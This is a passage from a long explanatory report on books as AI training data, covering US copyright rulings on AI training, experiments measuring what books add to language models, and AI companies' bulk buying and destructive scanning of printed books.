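A district court's decision binds only the parties to the case. Other judges may find it persuasive, but they don't have to follow it, even if they sit on the same court. A ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, would bind district judges there. The settlement ended the case before the Ninth Circuit could review the fair-use order, and the appeals over fees and payments are unlikely to raise fair use. Some rightsholders who left the settlement could still raise it. Writer Beware reports that about 100 authors and publishers have filed new lawsuits.

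On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit, which covers Delaware, upheld the decision against Ross, which is the closest thing to a higher court's view. Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'* describes the case as the first appellate fight over AI training and fair use. The ruling weakens any claim that training is always fair, but it doesn't bind courts in California. The judges also stressed that the case was not about generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, so Alsup's reason for setting Ross aside still holds. In *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, Madigan (2026) reads the decision as a warning to companies like Anthropic. He was writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rightsholders.

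The Copyright Alliance (2026) is trying to persuade a federal judge in New York not to follow Alsup. In a brief supporting the plaintiffs in the combined copyright cases against OpenAI, it argued that training is not transformative, that a market for training licences already exists, and that OpenAI was wrong to rely on either of the 2025 rulings.

Anthropic is also defending its use of song lyrics against music publishers in California. On 21 October the judge seemed open to its fair-use argument, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reported that nine days later she called the company's arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about which kinds of output were at issue. As of 5 November, US courts had not settled whether AI companies may train on copyrighted work, according to a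 review of the main cases in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026).

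## What experiments show books add to a model, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic bought its books because it believed they make a better model, but the public record doesn't show how large its "performance hit" was without the pirated books. Researchers outside the company have run their own experiments, and a lawsuit against Meta has made some of Meta's tests public.

People who say that books help a model may mean that it learns facts that are hard to find elsewhere, writes better prose, or becomes more capable in general, even at tasks unrelated to books. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support the others.

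The cleanest test would be to train two large models on equal amounts of text, one with books and one without. At commercial scale, this would cost as much as building two commercial models, so researchers train small models instead, or look for historical accidents that let them compare books within existing large models.

### Training with and without books

For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), researchers removed one group of sources at a time from the Pile and trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters on the rest. They then fine-tuned each model (trained it a little further on examples of a task) and tested it on questions from many fields. Books and varied web pages helped broadly, and the researchers advised developers to prioritize such sources more. Fine-tuning reduced the effects of the data mix but didn't eliminate them.

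The paper also describes a trade-off in which a developer may have to choose between good performance on biomedical text and on books, so the value of books depends partly on the test. Removing the books cut about 15% of the Pile's training mix, including some of its longest documents and much of its fiction, and the experiment can't show which of these losses hurt the model's performance. The models were also very small, with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters.

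In late 2023, organisations representing Norwegian publishers asked the government for compensation if developers trained models on their books. This led to *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (2024), a first attempt to measure how much copyrighted material helped Norwegian models. Adding books and newspapers tended to improve scores across a range of tasks, but adding fiction seemed to lower them.

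That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that novels are especially valuable, though it may be due as much to the tests as to the novels, since few standard tests measure storytelling. The results also may not carry over to English. The web has far less Norwegian text than English, so a large body of edited Norwegian is a bigger addition than the same amount of English would be.

Meta tested a much larger collection. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), it first downloaded LibGen in October 2022 to see whether the books were worth training on, and planned to arrange licences if they were. *Plaintiffs' Summary Judgment Reply and Opposition to Meta Summary Judgment* (2025), filed by the authors' lawyers, reports that Meta took more than two million works of fiction and that staff proposed to measure how performance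 changed with the amount of text, then decide which licences to buy. The results came in December. An internal message called the upside "negligible" and the legal limitations "significant", and Meta never trained a Llama model on that copy.

Another internal document supports the opposite conclusion. *Inside Meta's secret experiments that improve its AI models* (2025), a Business Insider article, describes tests in which Meta replaced part of Llama's training data with LibGen books and retrained the model. Its score on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, improved by 4.5% with books on science and technology as well as fiction, and by 6% with fiction alone. On SIQA, which asks about everyday social situations, the gains reached 5.5%. Because the books replaced other text, extra training doesn't explain the improvement. But the article doesn't give the model's size or say how much text Meta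 replaced.

BoolQ mainly tests reading, because it normally supplies a Wikipedia passage containing the answer to each question. Nick Vincent, a computing scientist at Simon Fraser University, pointed to a BoolQ question about whether elves and humans can mate in *The Lord of the Rings*, and said that only someone who had read Tolkien could be sure of the answer. But if Meta used BoolQ in the usual way, the gain suggests better comprehension and has little to do with knowing Tolkien.

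The higher score with fiction alone also does not show that science books did harm. Developers usually test on about 3,300 BoolQ questions. When two models each get about three-quarters of them right, the choice of questions can by chance produce a gap of about two percentage points between their scores. The difference between the 4.5% and 6% gains is smaller than that, but the gains themselves are larger.

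It isn't clear why one Meta test found almost no gain and another found gains of about 5%. The models, the tests or the share of books may have differed. The word "negligible" comes from a message that weighed the benefit against legal trouble, and the authors' lawyers quoted it to help argue that Meta had copied books it didn't go on to use.

Meta changed course within months. In spring 2023, after it had failed to get licences and the question had reached Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, it decided to train on LibGen. Judge Chhabria quoted an employee who thought the "best resources we can think of are definitely books", and noted that the head of generative AI had discussed spending up to $100 million on licences. Like Anthropic's purchases, this is good evidence of what the company believed about the value of books, but Meta could have been wrong.

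*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) measured what a model loses when its developer excludes websites that opt out of crawling. In models with 1.5 billion parameters, leaving out those pages made almost no difference to general knowledge, but scores fell in specialised fields such as biomedicine when major publishers were missing. The study tested web pages, so it doesn't show what books add. It suggests that for general ability one source of decent text can often replace another, while specialist material is harder to replace.

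There is moderate evidence that training a small model on some books, rather than none, improves its general ability. The evidence for large models is thin, and the studies' findings on fiction conflict. None of these experiments tested the increase that Anthropic paid for, from a few hundred thousand books to several million.

### What a model learns from a particular book

The evidence about facts is better. Jia and Nagaraj (2025), in *Cloze Encounters*, tested whether commercial models answer questions about a book more accurately if its full text was in Books3. They didn't have to train anything, because they could question finished models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

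The test, called name cloze, uses up to 100 passages from each book. Each passage is 40 to 60 tokens long and contains exactly one name, which is blanked out. In one passage from Rick Riordan's *The Lightning Thief*, somebody pulls his feet up onto a branch, and the answer is "Grover". The model had to give a single name without being told which book the passage came from. The score is the percentage of names it got right. People score 0% on similar tasks, so even a low score means that the model has learned something about the book.

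Jia and Nagaraj tested 12,916 books, of which 6,349 were in Books3. They couldn't compare the two groups directly, because a famous book is more likely both to be in a pirate collection and to have reviews, summaries and quotations on the web, from which a model could learn the same names.

They got around this with an accident in how Books3 came about. The collection reflects what one file-sharing site happened to hold, so it is rich in books from some years and poor in books from others. About 14% of its titles first appeared in 2013 or 2014, and very few after 2018. Jia and Nagaraj used publication year as an instrumental variable, meaning something that changes a book's chance of being in Books3 but, they argue, doesn't otherwise affect how well a model knows it. They began by estimating that chance:

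P = α + 7.7 × S

P is the probability that a book in the sample is in Books3, S is the share of Books3 titles that came out in the same year as the book, and α is a constant. About 7% of Books3 titles came out in 2013, so a book from that year was about 46 percentage points more likely to be in Books3 than a book from a year that supplied 1%.

They then checked whether models scored higher on books from the years that Books3 covered well. If a model gets 1.3 more names right per hundred for books from 2013 than for books from the 1% year, that difference understates the effect of being in Books3, because a 2013 book is only 46 percentage points more likely to be in it. The full effect is 1.3 ÷ 0.46, or about 2.8 more correct names per hundred, which is the size of the effect they found for GPT-3.5.

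The table gives their results. The 95% ranges are calculated from the standard errors they published.

| Model | Average score | Gain from being in Books3, in percentage points | 95% range | Gain relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 12% | 2.8 | 2.0 to 3.7 | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 2.3 | 1.5 to 3.1 | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 15% | 1.3 | 0.3 to 2.3 | 9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16% | 1.1 | 0.1 to 2.1 | 7% |
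| Claude 3 Haiku | 14% | 1.0 | 0.1 to 2.0 | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 0.1 | −0.3 to 0.4 | None detectable |

The estimate for Claude is only just distinguishable from zero. Anthropic released Claude 3 Haiku in March 2024, a month after hiring Turvey, so the model is very unlikely to have been trained on books he bought. If the effect is real, it suggests that Anthropic trained a commercial model on Books3. Anthropic's denial about LibGen and the Pirate Library Mirror doesn't cover Books3.

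The conclusion that OpenAI's models relied on Books3 more than the others is less secure than the overall finding, because the ranking of the models depends on the method. As a check, Jia and Nagaraj compared books published from 2011 to 2020 with all the others. With that simpler method, the five larger models gained almost equally, between 2.7 and 3.3 points, and even the small Llama gained 1.1.

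The choice of comparison books may also have hidden part of the effect. Jia and Nagaraj downloaded the text of their test books from LibGen, including the books that weren't in Books3. If a model was trained on LibGen, its training data could have included both groups, which would shrink the difference between them. Meta was using LibGen as training data by 2023, which could explain why the larger Llama had a high average score and a small gain. It wouldn't explain Claude's similar figures if Anthropic's denial is accurate.

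Publication year can matter for other reasons too. The sample runs to 2023, and a book from 2022 was too recent for some of the models to have encountered in any form. That would make books from the years Books3 covers look better known than later books, even if no company had used the collection.

Matthew Sag, in *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, objects to the word "performance" in the study's subtitle. Other researchers had used the same test in 2023 to find out which books ChatGPT had memorised, and Sag doesn't see how a measure of memorisation can also measure quality. Filling in a missing name is nearly the same exercise as pretraining, so exposure to the text is bound to help a model do it. Sag thinks one can learn "almost nothing" from the score about whether a model can translate, summarise or draft.

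The study's figures support Sag on this point. GPT-4o scored slightly lower than GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much less capable model. Jia and Nagaraj call their test narrow and say more work is needed to connect it to usefulness. But remembering who sat on the branch is a fair test of whether a model has learned facts from a book, so Sag's criticism barely weakens that more modest claim.

*Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) found a similar result for technical books. It tested OpenAI's models on 34 books from O'Reilly Media, a publisher of computing manuals that offers some pages free and keeps the rest behind a paywall. Each model had to tell a real passage from paraphrases of it. On the paywalled text, GPT-4o scored 82% on a scale where 50% amounts to guessing. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo was relatively better at recognising the free pages. The sample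 is small, and one of the researchers, Tim O'Reilly, runs O'Reilly Media. The test also measured only whether the models recognised the text, not whether they could apply it.

Small models retained much less in these studies. GPT-4o Mini showed no knowledge of the O'Reilly books, and the smaller Llama gained nothing measurable from Books3. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* tested verbatim recall of Steven Pinker's *Enlightenment Now* and found an extraction rate of 1.24% for Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters and 5.16% for the version with 70 billion. Experiments with small models therefore probably understate the value of a large library to a company like Anthropic, which trains very large models.

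### Obscure books and the case for buying everything

Jia and Nagaraj also divided the books they studied into four groups by the number of reviews on Goodreads, a website where readers rate books, and estimated the effect for each group. The fewer reviews a book had, the more its presence in Books3 helped. They think this is because a model can learn about a popular book from reviews, summaries and discussions, but the full text may be the only source for an obscure one.

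For books with more than 1,000 reviews, the estimated effect was negative, as if training on the book had made the model worse at naming its characters. Jia and Nagaraj call this puzzling. Age may be part of the reason. An old book that still attracts thousands of reviews, such as *The Catcher in the Rye*, is usually a classic that people have quoted for decades, and it comes from a year with few books in Books3. A bestseller from 2013 comes from a year with many books in Books3, but people have had much less time to quote it. The method would then wrongly attribute the effect of the classics' fame to Books3. If so, publication year also affects what models know in ways unrelated to Books3, and the estimates for the less popular groups deserve some caution as well.

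The general pattern is still plausible, and it would help explain why Anthropic preferred every book over a smaller number of acclaimed ones. The web already describes acclaimed books at length, so a famous novel adds few facts to a model already trained on the web, while an unreviewed local history may add many.

Meta came to a similar view in 2024. According to *Plaintiffs' Summary Judgment Reply and Opposition to Meta Summary Judgment*, the company had downloaded several shadow libraries and estimated that it still had only 5% of the world's book content. It planned to compare its holdings with a list of all books and approach only the publishers with the most missing titles, apparently without considering their prestige.

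People rarely ask about obscure books, which weakens the case for buying everything. Knowing the characters in a forgotten novel is little use to a company if no customer mentions it. The case is stronger for nonfiction, which made up about 70% of the test books whose genre was known. An out-of-print manual on repairing canal locks may be the only detailed account of its subject, and someone with a broken lock gate will want that information. But name cloze only tests whether a model can fill in missing names, so it can't show whether the model has learned how to repair the gate.

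Meta argued in its *Reply in Support of Its Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) that any individual book makes an "infinitesimally small" contribution to a model's performance. On average this must be nearly right, since a book of 160,000 tokens is about one hundred-millionth of the 15 trillion tokens Meta used for Llama 3. Jia and Nagaraj wrote that they could refute the idea that any single source has a negligible effect, but their evidence comes from questions about the same books the model was trained on, whereas Meta was talking about overall performance. A book can noticeably affect a model's answers about that book while having almost no effect on its other answers.

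Whether books are worth buying therefore depends heavily on their price. If each book adds a few facts that few people will need, it may be worth $10 but is unlikely to be worth $5,000. Buying millions of cheap second-hand copies makes sense on those terms. However, the books tested all existed in digital form, and nobody has measured the effect of books that exist only on paper. Those probably have even fewer reviews and summaries online, so a model could learn more new facts from them.

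### Long documents

Training on books may also help a model handle long inputs. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Chhabria gave this as a main reason developers value books. One of Meta's expert witnesses had called books "long but consistent", because they keep one style and a coherent structure over hundreds of pages. A model that handles long text well can process longer prompts and use what a user said much earlier in a conversation.

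*How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)* (2024) describes a direct test in which researchers further trained the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on a mix of 60% long documents and 40% short ones. They kept the short documents the same and used books, computer code or both for the long ones. They then tested the models on inputs of 32,000 and 64,000 tokens.

The researchers joined all the files in each code repository, the folder where programmers keep a project's files, into a single long document. Training on code alone gave the best scores on recall, which means finding a particular item in a long input. Books helped more with summarising, sorting search results by relevance and learning a new task from examples in the prompt. An equal mix of code and books was best overall, and performance on short inputs hardly changed.

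The difference makes some sense because a program refers to exact names defined many files earlier, so precise recall helps a model predict the next line. The end of a biography depends more loosely on the earlier chapters, which is closer to what a summary requires.

This is the best-controlled evidence that books add something other text doesn't fully replace. It covers one model size and inputs of up to 64,000 tokens, which is shorter than most books. It also doesn't show that a developer needs millions of books. The researchers' sources contained 33.2 billion tokens in books of at least 64,000 tokens, or about 207,000 books at the average length in Books3. They contained almost three times as much code in long documents, at 98.8 billion tokens.

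Some developers don't use books at this stage. *Seed-Coder* (2025) describes a programming model whose developers extended its context window from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens using code and code-related web pages. For the main programming languages, they ordered the files in each repository by dependency and split very large projects into several documents. Programmers have less need for a model that can summarise novels, and the developers didn't test whether books would have worked better.

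The number of books needed depends on how long this kind of training lasts. Seed-Coder's continued pretraining used about a trillion tokens. At that length, the best mix from the 2024 experiment, which was 30% books, would require 300 billion tokens of book text. That is about 1.9 million books used once, or fewer than half a million used four times each. A company planning training on that scale could use a library the size of Anthropic's, but the published experiments don't show how much a model would gain from it.

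### Prose

Good writing is the reason given most often in Anthropic's documents and the one outsiders have tested least. The best-known experiment is *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025). Writers with a master's degree in creative writing, as well as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, wrote passages of up to 450 words imitating 50 award-winning authors, including Nobel laureates and Booker Prize winners. Readers then chose the better passage in each pair without knowing who or what had written it. They included 28 people with the same kind of degree and a group of college-educated general readers.

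When the models had only instructions and examples in the prompt, the trained readers strongly preferred the human writers. The researchers then fine-tuned a model on individual authors' books, and both groups of readers preferred the model's version, general readers by the wider margin. Software that detects AI writing flagged 97% of the passages from the prompted models and only 3% of those from the fine-tuned ones.

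So a model can learn to write attractive prose from good books. But the experiment trained a model intensively on one author at a time, after pretraining. Anthropic was buying books for pretraining, where each book is a tiny part of the training data. Passages of 450 words also can't show whether a model can sustain a plot, and imitating a celebrated author is a different task from writing a clear email.

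The results for the prompted models, if anything, weaken the theory behind the purchases. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had been training on books for years, but trained readers still preferred human writing, and detection software identified almost everything the models wrote as AI-generated. Pretraining on books was evidently not enough to prevent this, perhaps because later stages of training, which teach a model to be a helpful assistant, push its prose towards a uniform style that fine-tuning can undo. But the models might have written even worse without the books.

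Documents from the Meta case show that Meta's staff also connected books with style. According to the plaintiffs' lawyers, staff often gave "creativity" as the reason for wanting novels. Meta produced fine-tuning data meant to reproduce the style of Junot Díaz, one of the plaintiffs, and senior researchers discussed making Llama write like Kurt Vonnegut and William Faulkner. Emily Bender, an expert witness for the plaintiffs, argued that a model must train on enough literary fiction to produce text resembling it. She is very likely right, but her argument doesn't establish how much is enough. Developers can get plenty of amateur fiction from the web, and older novels are free.

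None of these studies compares the prose of two models that differ only in whether their pretraining included books. Anthropic's own ablation study may have made that comparison, but the company has published no results. The public evidence suggests that a developer who cared only about style could fine-tune a model on a few shelves of excellent books, and would have little reason to scan millions of ordinary ones.

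## Other buyers and the demand for books printed before 2022, 2026

By 2026 Anthropic was probably not the only AI company buying printed books in bulk. In mid-January Ingram Content Group, a large American book wholesaler, wrote to publishers about a "growing trend" of AI companies buying physical books, possibly to scan them for training. Publishers Weekly (2026) printed the letter on 19 January, eight days before the Washington Post reported on Anthropic's unsealed files. Ingram gave no figures and did not name the buyers, who may have included Anthropic.

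Publishers could fill in a form to stop Ingram from knowingly selling their books to AI companies. The form covered a publisher's whole catalogue, and Ingram admitted that it might not know why a customer wanted a book. The business writer Josh Bernoff called the offer "performative" and pointed out that a bookshop could buy from Ingram and resell to Google. Ingram also has no control over second-hand sales. E-books, unlike paperbacks, need a licence, and in *AI Content Licensing*, Ingram offers to license their text to AI developers only if the publisher opts in.

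### From the unsealed files to the summer's outcry

*Inside an AI Start-Up's Plan to Scan and Dispose of Millions* (Price, 2026) reproduced part of the Post's report on the unsealed files. According to Anthropic's notes from a content meeting in March 2024, the Strand, a New York bookshop, was "interested in providing used books", but the shop told the Post that it never sold Anthropic any.

The story reached a much larger public in late July. The SmarterArticles blog post *Cut Apart for AI Training* (2026) traces this to a summary posted on X on 26 July, six days after final approval of Anthropic's settlement. Elon Musk replied the next day, and dozens of outlets then rewrote the story, often from one another's coverage. One post lamenting that companies had shredded the "sum of human thought" reached 18 million views, according to Bruggeman. Some coverage treated the January documents as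 new.

A few days earlier, on 21 July, the technology news site 404 Media had described an offer by another company, ISBNdb, which runs a large database of book details. *AI Companies Are Buying Tons of Old Books* quotes ISBNdb's claim, made to AI developers on its website, that the "world's best AI training data is sitting on a shelf". ISBNdb offered to find developers between 1,000 and one million printed books, promised a confidentiality agreement with every order, and acknowledged that "the optics problem is real".

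ISBNdb took the page down and on 30 July announced that it "has never purchased, scanned, or sold a book", as 404 Media reported. It said the page was a test of market interest in a service it never launched. Piper reports in *What's Actually Being Lost When AI Destroys Books* that Alex Reisner of The Atlantic found no bookseller with a record of an order from ISBNdb. The page shows that a company close to the book trade thought AI developers might want this service, but there is no evidence that ISBNdb ever provided it.

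### Amazon's scanning site in Las Vegas

404 Media found firmer evidence about Amazon in August. A bookseller had received an order for about 1,000 books through Biblio, an online marketplace, and agreed to hide an Apple AirTag tracker in one of them. According to GeekWire, the book flew from California to Milwaukee, spent two weeks in a warehouse near Kenosha, Wisconsin, and went by truck to an Amazon building in Las Vegas.

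The building's main business is printing books to order, which at first confused the reporter, Emanuel Maiberg. But the AirTag was at the north end, where Amazon runs a separate operation called VGT3, whose logo is a dinosaur with a book in its claws. According to 404 Media's *We Tracked a Shipment of Rare Books*, employees said they received huge shipments of books there, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages.

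An employee gave a fuller account in 404 Media's *Inside the Warehouse Where Amazon Scans and Destroys Books for AI Training*. Workers unpacked the books and scanned their barcodes, apparently to remove duplicates and titles Amazon didn't need. Other workers then cut off the spines one book at a time and fed the pages into 20 to 25 scanners. The loose sheets from different books ended up mixed in cardboard bins about six feet tall. Some books came from libraries, including many from the University of London, and others were new and still sealed. There were German and Russian books, and whole pallets of Japanese ones.

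If each scanner handled 100 sheets a minute for 16 hours a day, five days a week, 20 to 25 scanners could scan three to four million 300-page books a year. Amazon seems to have had trouble finding that many books. Workers wrote on a forum that the site ran short of books earlier in 2026 and at one point ran out, according to The Next Web's *An AirTag in a rare book*. Some feared that the site would close. A shortage of stock at the big dealers would help explain why small shops began to receive bulk orders.

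A second bookseller's trackers support the story. Dow Jones' *AI's Need for Content Has Put Rare-Book Dealers in a Bind*, the text of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that she hid them in two shipments in June and July. One book went through Kenosha to a spot in Las Vegas near at least two Amazon sites, and then to Mexicali, Mexico, where the map shows a recycled-paper factory. The other ended up at an industrial complex in Addison, Illinois, where a company with a large book-scanning business has an address, but nobody has said who its client was.

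Amazon's only public explanation is that it buys books "to help develop and improve the products and services our customers use". In an NPR interview, Maiberg said Amazon had confirmed that the warehouse was used for AI training data (Boise State Public Radio, *Why tech companies are buying up tons of rare old books*, 2026). But the statement he then quoted doesn't mention AI, and Amazon gave GeekWire the same one. He also thought the site had originally served another purpose. Managers had told workers that the scans were for Kindle e-books, which is possible, although publishers normally supply the files for those. The workers' accounts leave little doubt that Amazon buys books and destroys them in scanning. Training AI is the most likely reason, but Amazon hasn't said so in its own words.

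### Who else is buying

Musk's reply on X suggests that SpaceX was also scanning books, or planned to. He wrote that he had asked its AI team to keep any rare books and scan them "the hard way vs just cutting off the spine". SpaceX did not answer the Journal's questions.

The company 2077AI, which describes itself as a non-profit based in Singapore, tried to buy books more openly. It emailed Pieter de Vries, an antiquarian book dealer in the Netherlands, a list of 3,001 titles and asked for shipping costs to China. De Vries thought the email was spam, according to *This Dutch bookseller thought a request for 3,000 copies was 'spam'* (Sataua, 2026). Most of the titles were academic books from 2020 and 2021, on subjects from engineering to medicine. The email didn't mention AI, and 2077AI did not reply to questions about it.

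Most of the remaining evidence comes from orders booksellers have received since 2025. The buyers used names such as Red Sparrow Project and Blue Finch Project, ordered dozens or hundreds of unrelated titles at a time, and didn't haggle. A New York bookseller raised her prices by 10% and the orders kept coming, according to Hell Gate's *The AI Book Devourer Is Feasting on New York's Bookstores*. When she asked the marketplace Alibris about the orders, it said they came from a new client and that it didn't know where the books ended up.

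Booksellers also noticed that the orders almost never included books too old to have an ISBN. They suspected that the buyers were working through a list of ISBNs, which would explain why the books had no common subject. Such a list would also fit the process in Las Vegas, where workers scanned each book's barcode before anyone cut it. But ordinary resellers use barcodes too, so buying by ISBN doesn't by itself show that a buyer is an AI company.

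Booksellers in several countries named Zoom Books, a Canadian company that calls itself a book recycler, as a bulk buyer, and one German shop received large orders from it between 3 and 5 a.m. every night, according to Washington Monthly. Zoom denies digitising books, and says that it resells them intact and recycles only those it can't place. The Next Web's *Booksellers fear their rarest books are being pulped to feed AI* reports that the company, citing confidential contracts, would not say whether it sells intact books to AI companies. Anthropic said it had never bought from Zoom.

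The evidence that other large developers cut up books is weaker still. Literary Hub's *Now Amazon is destroying rare books to train its AI* suggests that lawsuits against Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI point to similar practices, but gives no example of any of them doing so. The best-documented of those lawsuits, against Meta, concerned downloaded books. Other developers may well be buying printed books, since this is lawful in the United States on Alsup's reasoning and easy to conceal by using an intermediary, but nobody has shown that they are.

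### Text without machine writing

ISBNdb had also given AI developers a newer reason to buy old books, promising on its page that "pre-LLM" print would be free of text written by language models. The usual cut-off is 2022, because OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. 404 Media made the argument in its headline, and Gizmodo's *Used Booksellers Are Racking Up Huge Sales* repeated it, saying that only humans wrote books until about 2022.

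The fear behind this is model collapse, in which models get worse by training on the output of earlier models. The best-known experiment is by Shumailov and colleagues, who published *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* in Nature in July 2024. They fine-tuned a small language model from Meta, with 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia articles. They then had it write a new dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

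Rare words and facts disappear first. A model learns from a limited sample, so it tends to underestimate how often unusual things occur. Its writing contains fewer of them, and the next model has fewer examples to learn from. In another version of the experiment, Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10% of the original articles in every generation's training data, and the models got only slightly worse.

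Gerstgrasser and colleagues had already answered an earlier version of this work in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). They objected that in reality new text joins the old text instead of replacing it. For a simple statistical model, linear regression, they calculated how the error grows. If each generation trains only on the previous one's output, every round adds the same amount of error, so the total after n generations is n times the original. If each generation trains on everything so far, the newest data makes up only 1/n of the total. Its contribution to the squared error shrinks to 1/n², and the total is at most

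E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

Here E is the error of the first model. However long the sum continues, it never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

| Generations | Error if new data replaces old | Upper limit if data accumulates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × E | 1 × E |
| 5 | 5 × E | 1.46 × E |
| 10 | 10 × E | 1.55 × E |
| 100 | 100 × E | 1.63 × E |

Small language models trained on children's stories showed the same pattern, deteriorating when the data was replaced and remaining stable when it accumulated. But in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), Dohmatob and colleagues later showed, also for regression, that adding more data can stop improving a model if even 1% of the training data is synthetic. The two results are compatible, because a model can remain stable and still perform worse than one trained entirely on human text.

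So the danger depends on how much machine-written text is in the data, how good it is, and whether the developer keeps the human text. Anthropic's spokesperson told Tom's Guide, for *Millions of books are reportedly being slaughtered to train AI*, that Claude trains partly on "data we generate ourselves". Maiberg's simpler account to NPR, that AI companies tried training on generated text, found that it caused collapse and turned to books, is therefore too strong, at least for Anthropic. The company evidently objects, if at all, only to machine-written text that gets into its data by accident.

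Developers can also get text from before ChatGPT from old copies of the web, such as Common Crawl's. An unscanned book from 1985 is therefore useful mainly because the model hasn't been trained on it. The book also contains no machine-written text, and the date on the title page is enough to establish this, so the developer doesn't have to check for it.

The buyers' orders only partly support the idea that they wanted old text because it was free of machine writing. The list from 2077AI fits this idea quite well, since academic books from 2020 and 2021 are about as recent as a buyer can get without risking much machine-written text. But the list could equally have been meant to fill a gap in an existing collection. The new, sealed books in Las Vegas might have been reprints of older titles, but they don't suggest that Amazon was avoiding recent stock.

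Nobody has quoted this reason from Anthropic's 2024 documents. Anthropic set out to acquire all the books in the world, apparently with no cut-off year. The co-founder who complained of "low quality internet speak" was comparing books with the way people write online, and did so in January 2023, when ChatGPT was two months old. One press report attributes a concern about model collapse to Anthropic's planning documents, but it quotes none of them. An early version of the Nature paper had been public since May 2023, so somebody at Anthropic could have had the idea. On the present evidence, though, sellers and commentators added this reason in 2026.

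### What the scanners destroy

Much of the summer's anger was about rare books. Anthropic answered that "none of our data acquisition programs buy and destroy rare or antiquarian books", and that it buys from regular commercial markets. It did not define "rare", which has at least two meanings in the trade. Maiberg told NPR that people imagine a first edition of *Oliver Twist*, but that the books in these orders were mostly rare because few people had ever wanted them. He mentioned books on niche subjects, self-published works and manuals for products that no longer exist.

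Anthropic's claim is easy to believe for antiquarian books. The Oregon bookseller Scott Brown points out in *Thoughts on Bookselling in the Age of AI* that the company's lawyers defined a book as a work with an ISBN, which excludes most books from before 1970. It is harder to believe that the millions of books included no scarce modern ones, since Anthropic wanted one copy of every title and an academic monograph may have had a print run of a few hundred.

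Derek Walker, an Edinburgh bookseller, told the BBC in remarks quoted by Gizmodo that if libraries hold 75 of the 100 printed copies of an academic text, the book is rare on the market, but destroying one copy is "perhaps not such a great loss". Walker has also sold the only known surviving copy of an eighteenth-century edition, and destroying that would have been a greater loss. No bookseller or journalist has yet shown that an AI company destroyed the only known copy of an edition. The buyers' apparent preference for books with ISBNs makes this less likely, but nobody outside these companies has a list of what they scanned.

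Many booksellers welcomed the orders. Mike Floreani, who sells books online from Texas, told the Journal that the orders took "dead stock" he had considered recycling, and denied that the titles were cultural artifacts. A dealer in South Africa told Brown that without the orders he would almost certainly have had to dump volumes of Afrikaans poetry and obscure local histories. Other sellers cancelled orders and accepted lower ratings on the marketplaces. Brown was reluctant to send a buyer a Ray Bradbury book that the author had inscribed to a customer he knew, and asked another dealer to supply an unsigned copy.

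Librarians regularly discard books to make room for new ones, a practice they call weeding. Sharon McKellar of the Oakland Public Library explains in 99% Invisible's *Weeding is Fundamental* that they follow specific guidelines. Bruggeman, who defends the scanning, recalls that the San Francisco Public Library once sent a few hundred thousand books to a landfill because its new building was too small. When he resold books from library sales as a student, 60 to 70% of each load wasn't worth listing. Scanning a book before recycling it at least preserves a copy of its text.

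The comparison is fair for common books but weaker for scarce ones. Librarians decide which titles to keep, while a company that wants one copy of everything buys the last copy on the market as readily as a surplus bestseller. Several companies doing this would need several copies of each title. The scans also stay private, so the public can't read them in place of the lost book. Piper adds that even outdated travel guides and software manuals together form a record of what ordinary people read, and that nobody is counting how many copies remain.

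Brown would like AI companies to scan books without cutting them. He notes that Turvey had helped lead Google's project, which left its books intact, and he thinks Anthropic could have done the same for a few million dollars more. His estimate is roughly right. Keeping the bindings on two million books would add about 450,000 hours of scanning. At $20 an hour, the extra labour would cost $9 million, or $4.50 a book. Anthropic could have afforded that, but it would also have needed many more scanning stations and a place to store two million books that few people wanted.

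If Anthropic had kept the books, it also could not have argued that each file replaced a paper copy, the argument that persuaded Alsup. SmarterArticles complains that the law therefore rewards destroying books. A cheaper compromise would be to check each title against library catalogues and scan only the scarce ones by hand, which is close to what Musk said he had asked for.

AI developers can also get the text of old library books without buying or cutting them. In June 2025 Harvard University began releasing nearly one million books to AI researchers, in 254 languages and from as early as the fifteenth century, according to The Star's *AI chatbots need more books* (2025). OpenAI and Microsoft took part in the project (O'Brien, *OpenAI and Microsoft are teaming up with Harvard's libraries*, 2025). The books contain no AI-generated writing, but the release began with works out of copyright,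 so it can't replace the modern textbooks and manuals that bulk buyers have been ordering.

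## What became of the predicted shortage, 2025 to 2026

Epoch's researchers predicted in 2022 that high-quality text would probably run out before 2026. 2026 is almost over and models have kept improving, partly because developers found ways to train them with less new human writing.

### Whether the forecast dates still stand

The standard estimate of the supply of usable public text is still the 2024 figure of about 300 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues estimated an 80% chance that developers would fully use that supply between 2026 and 2032, so it is too early to call their forecast wrong.

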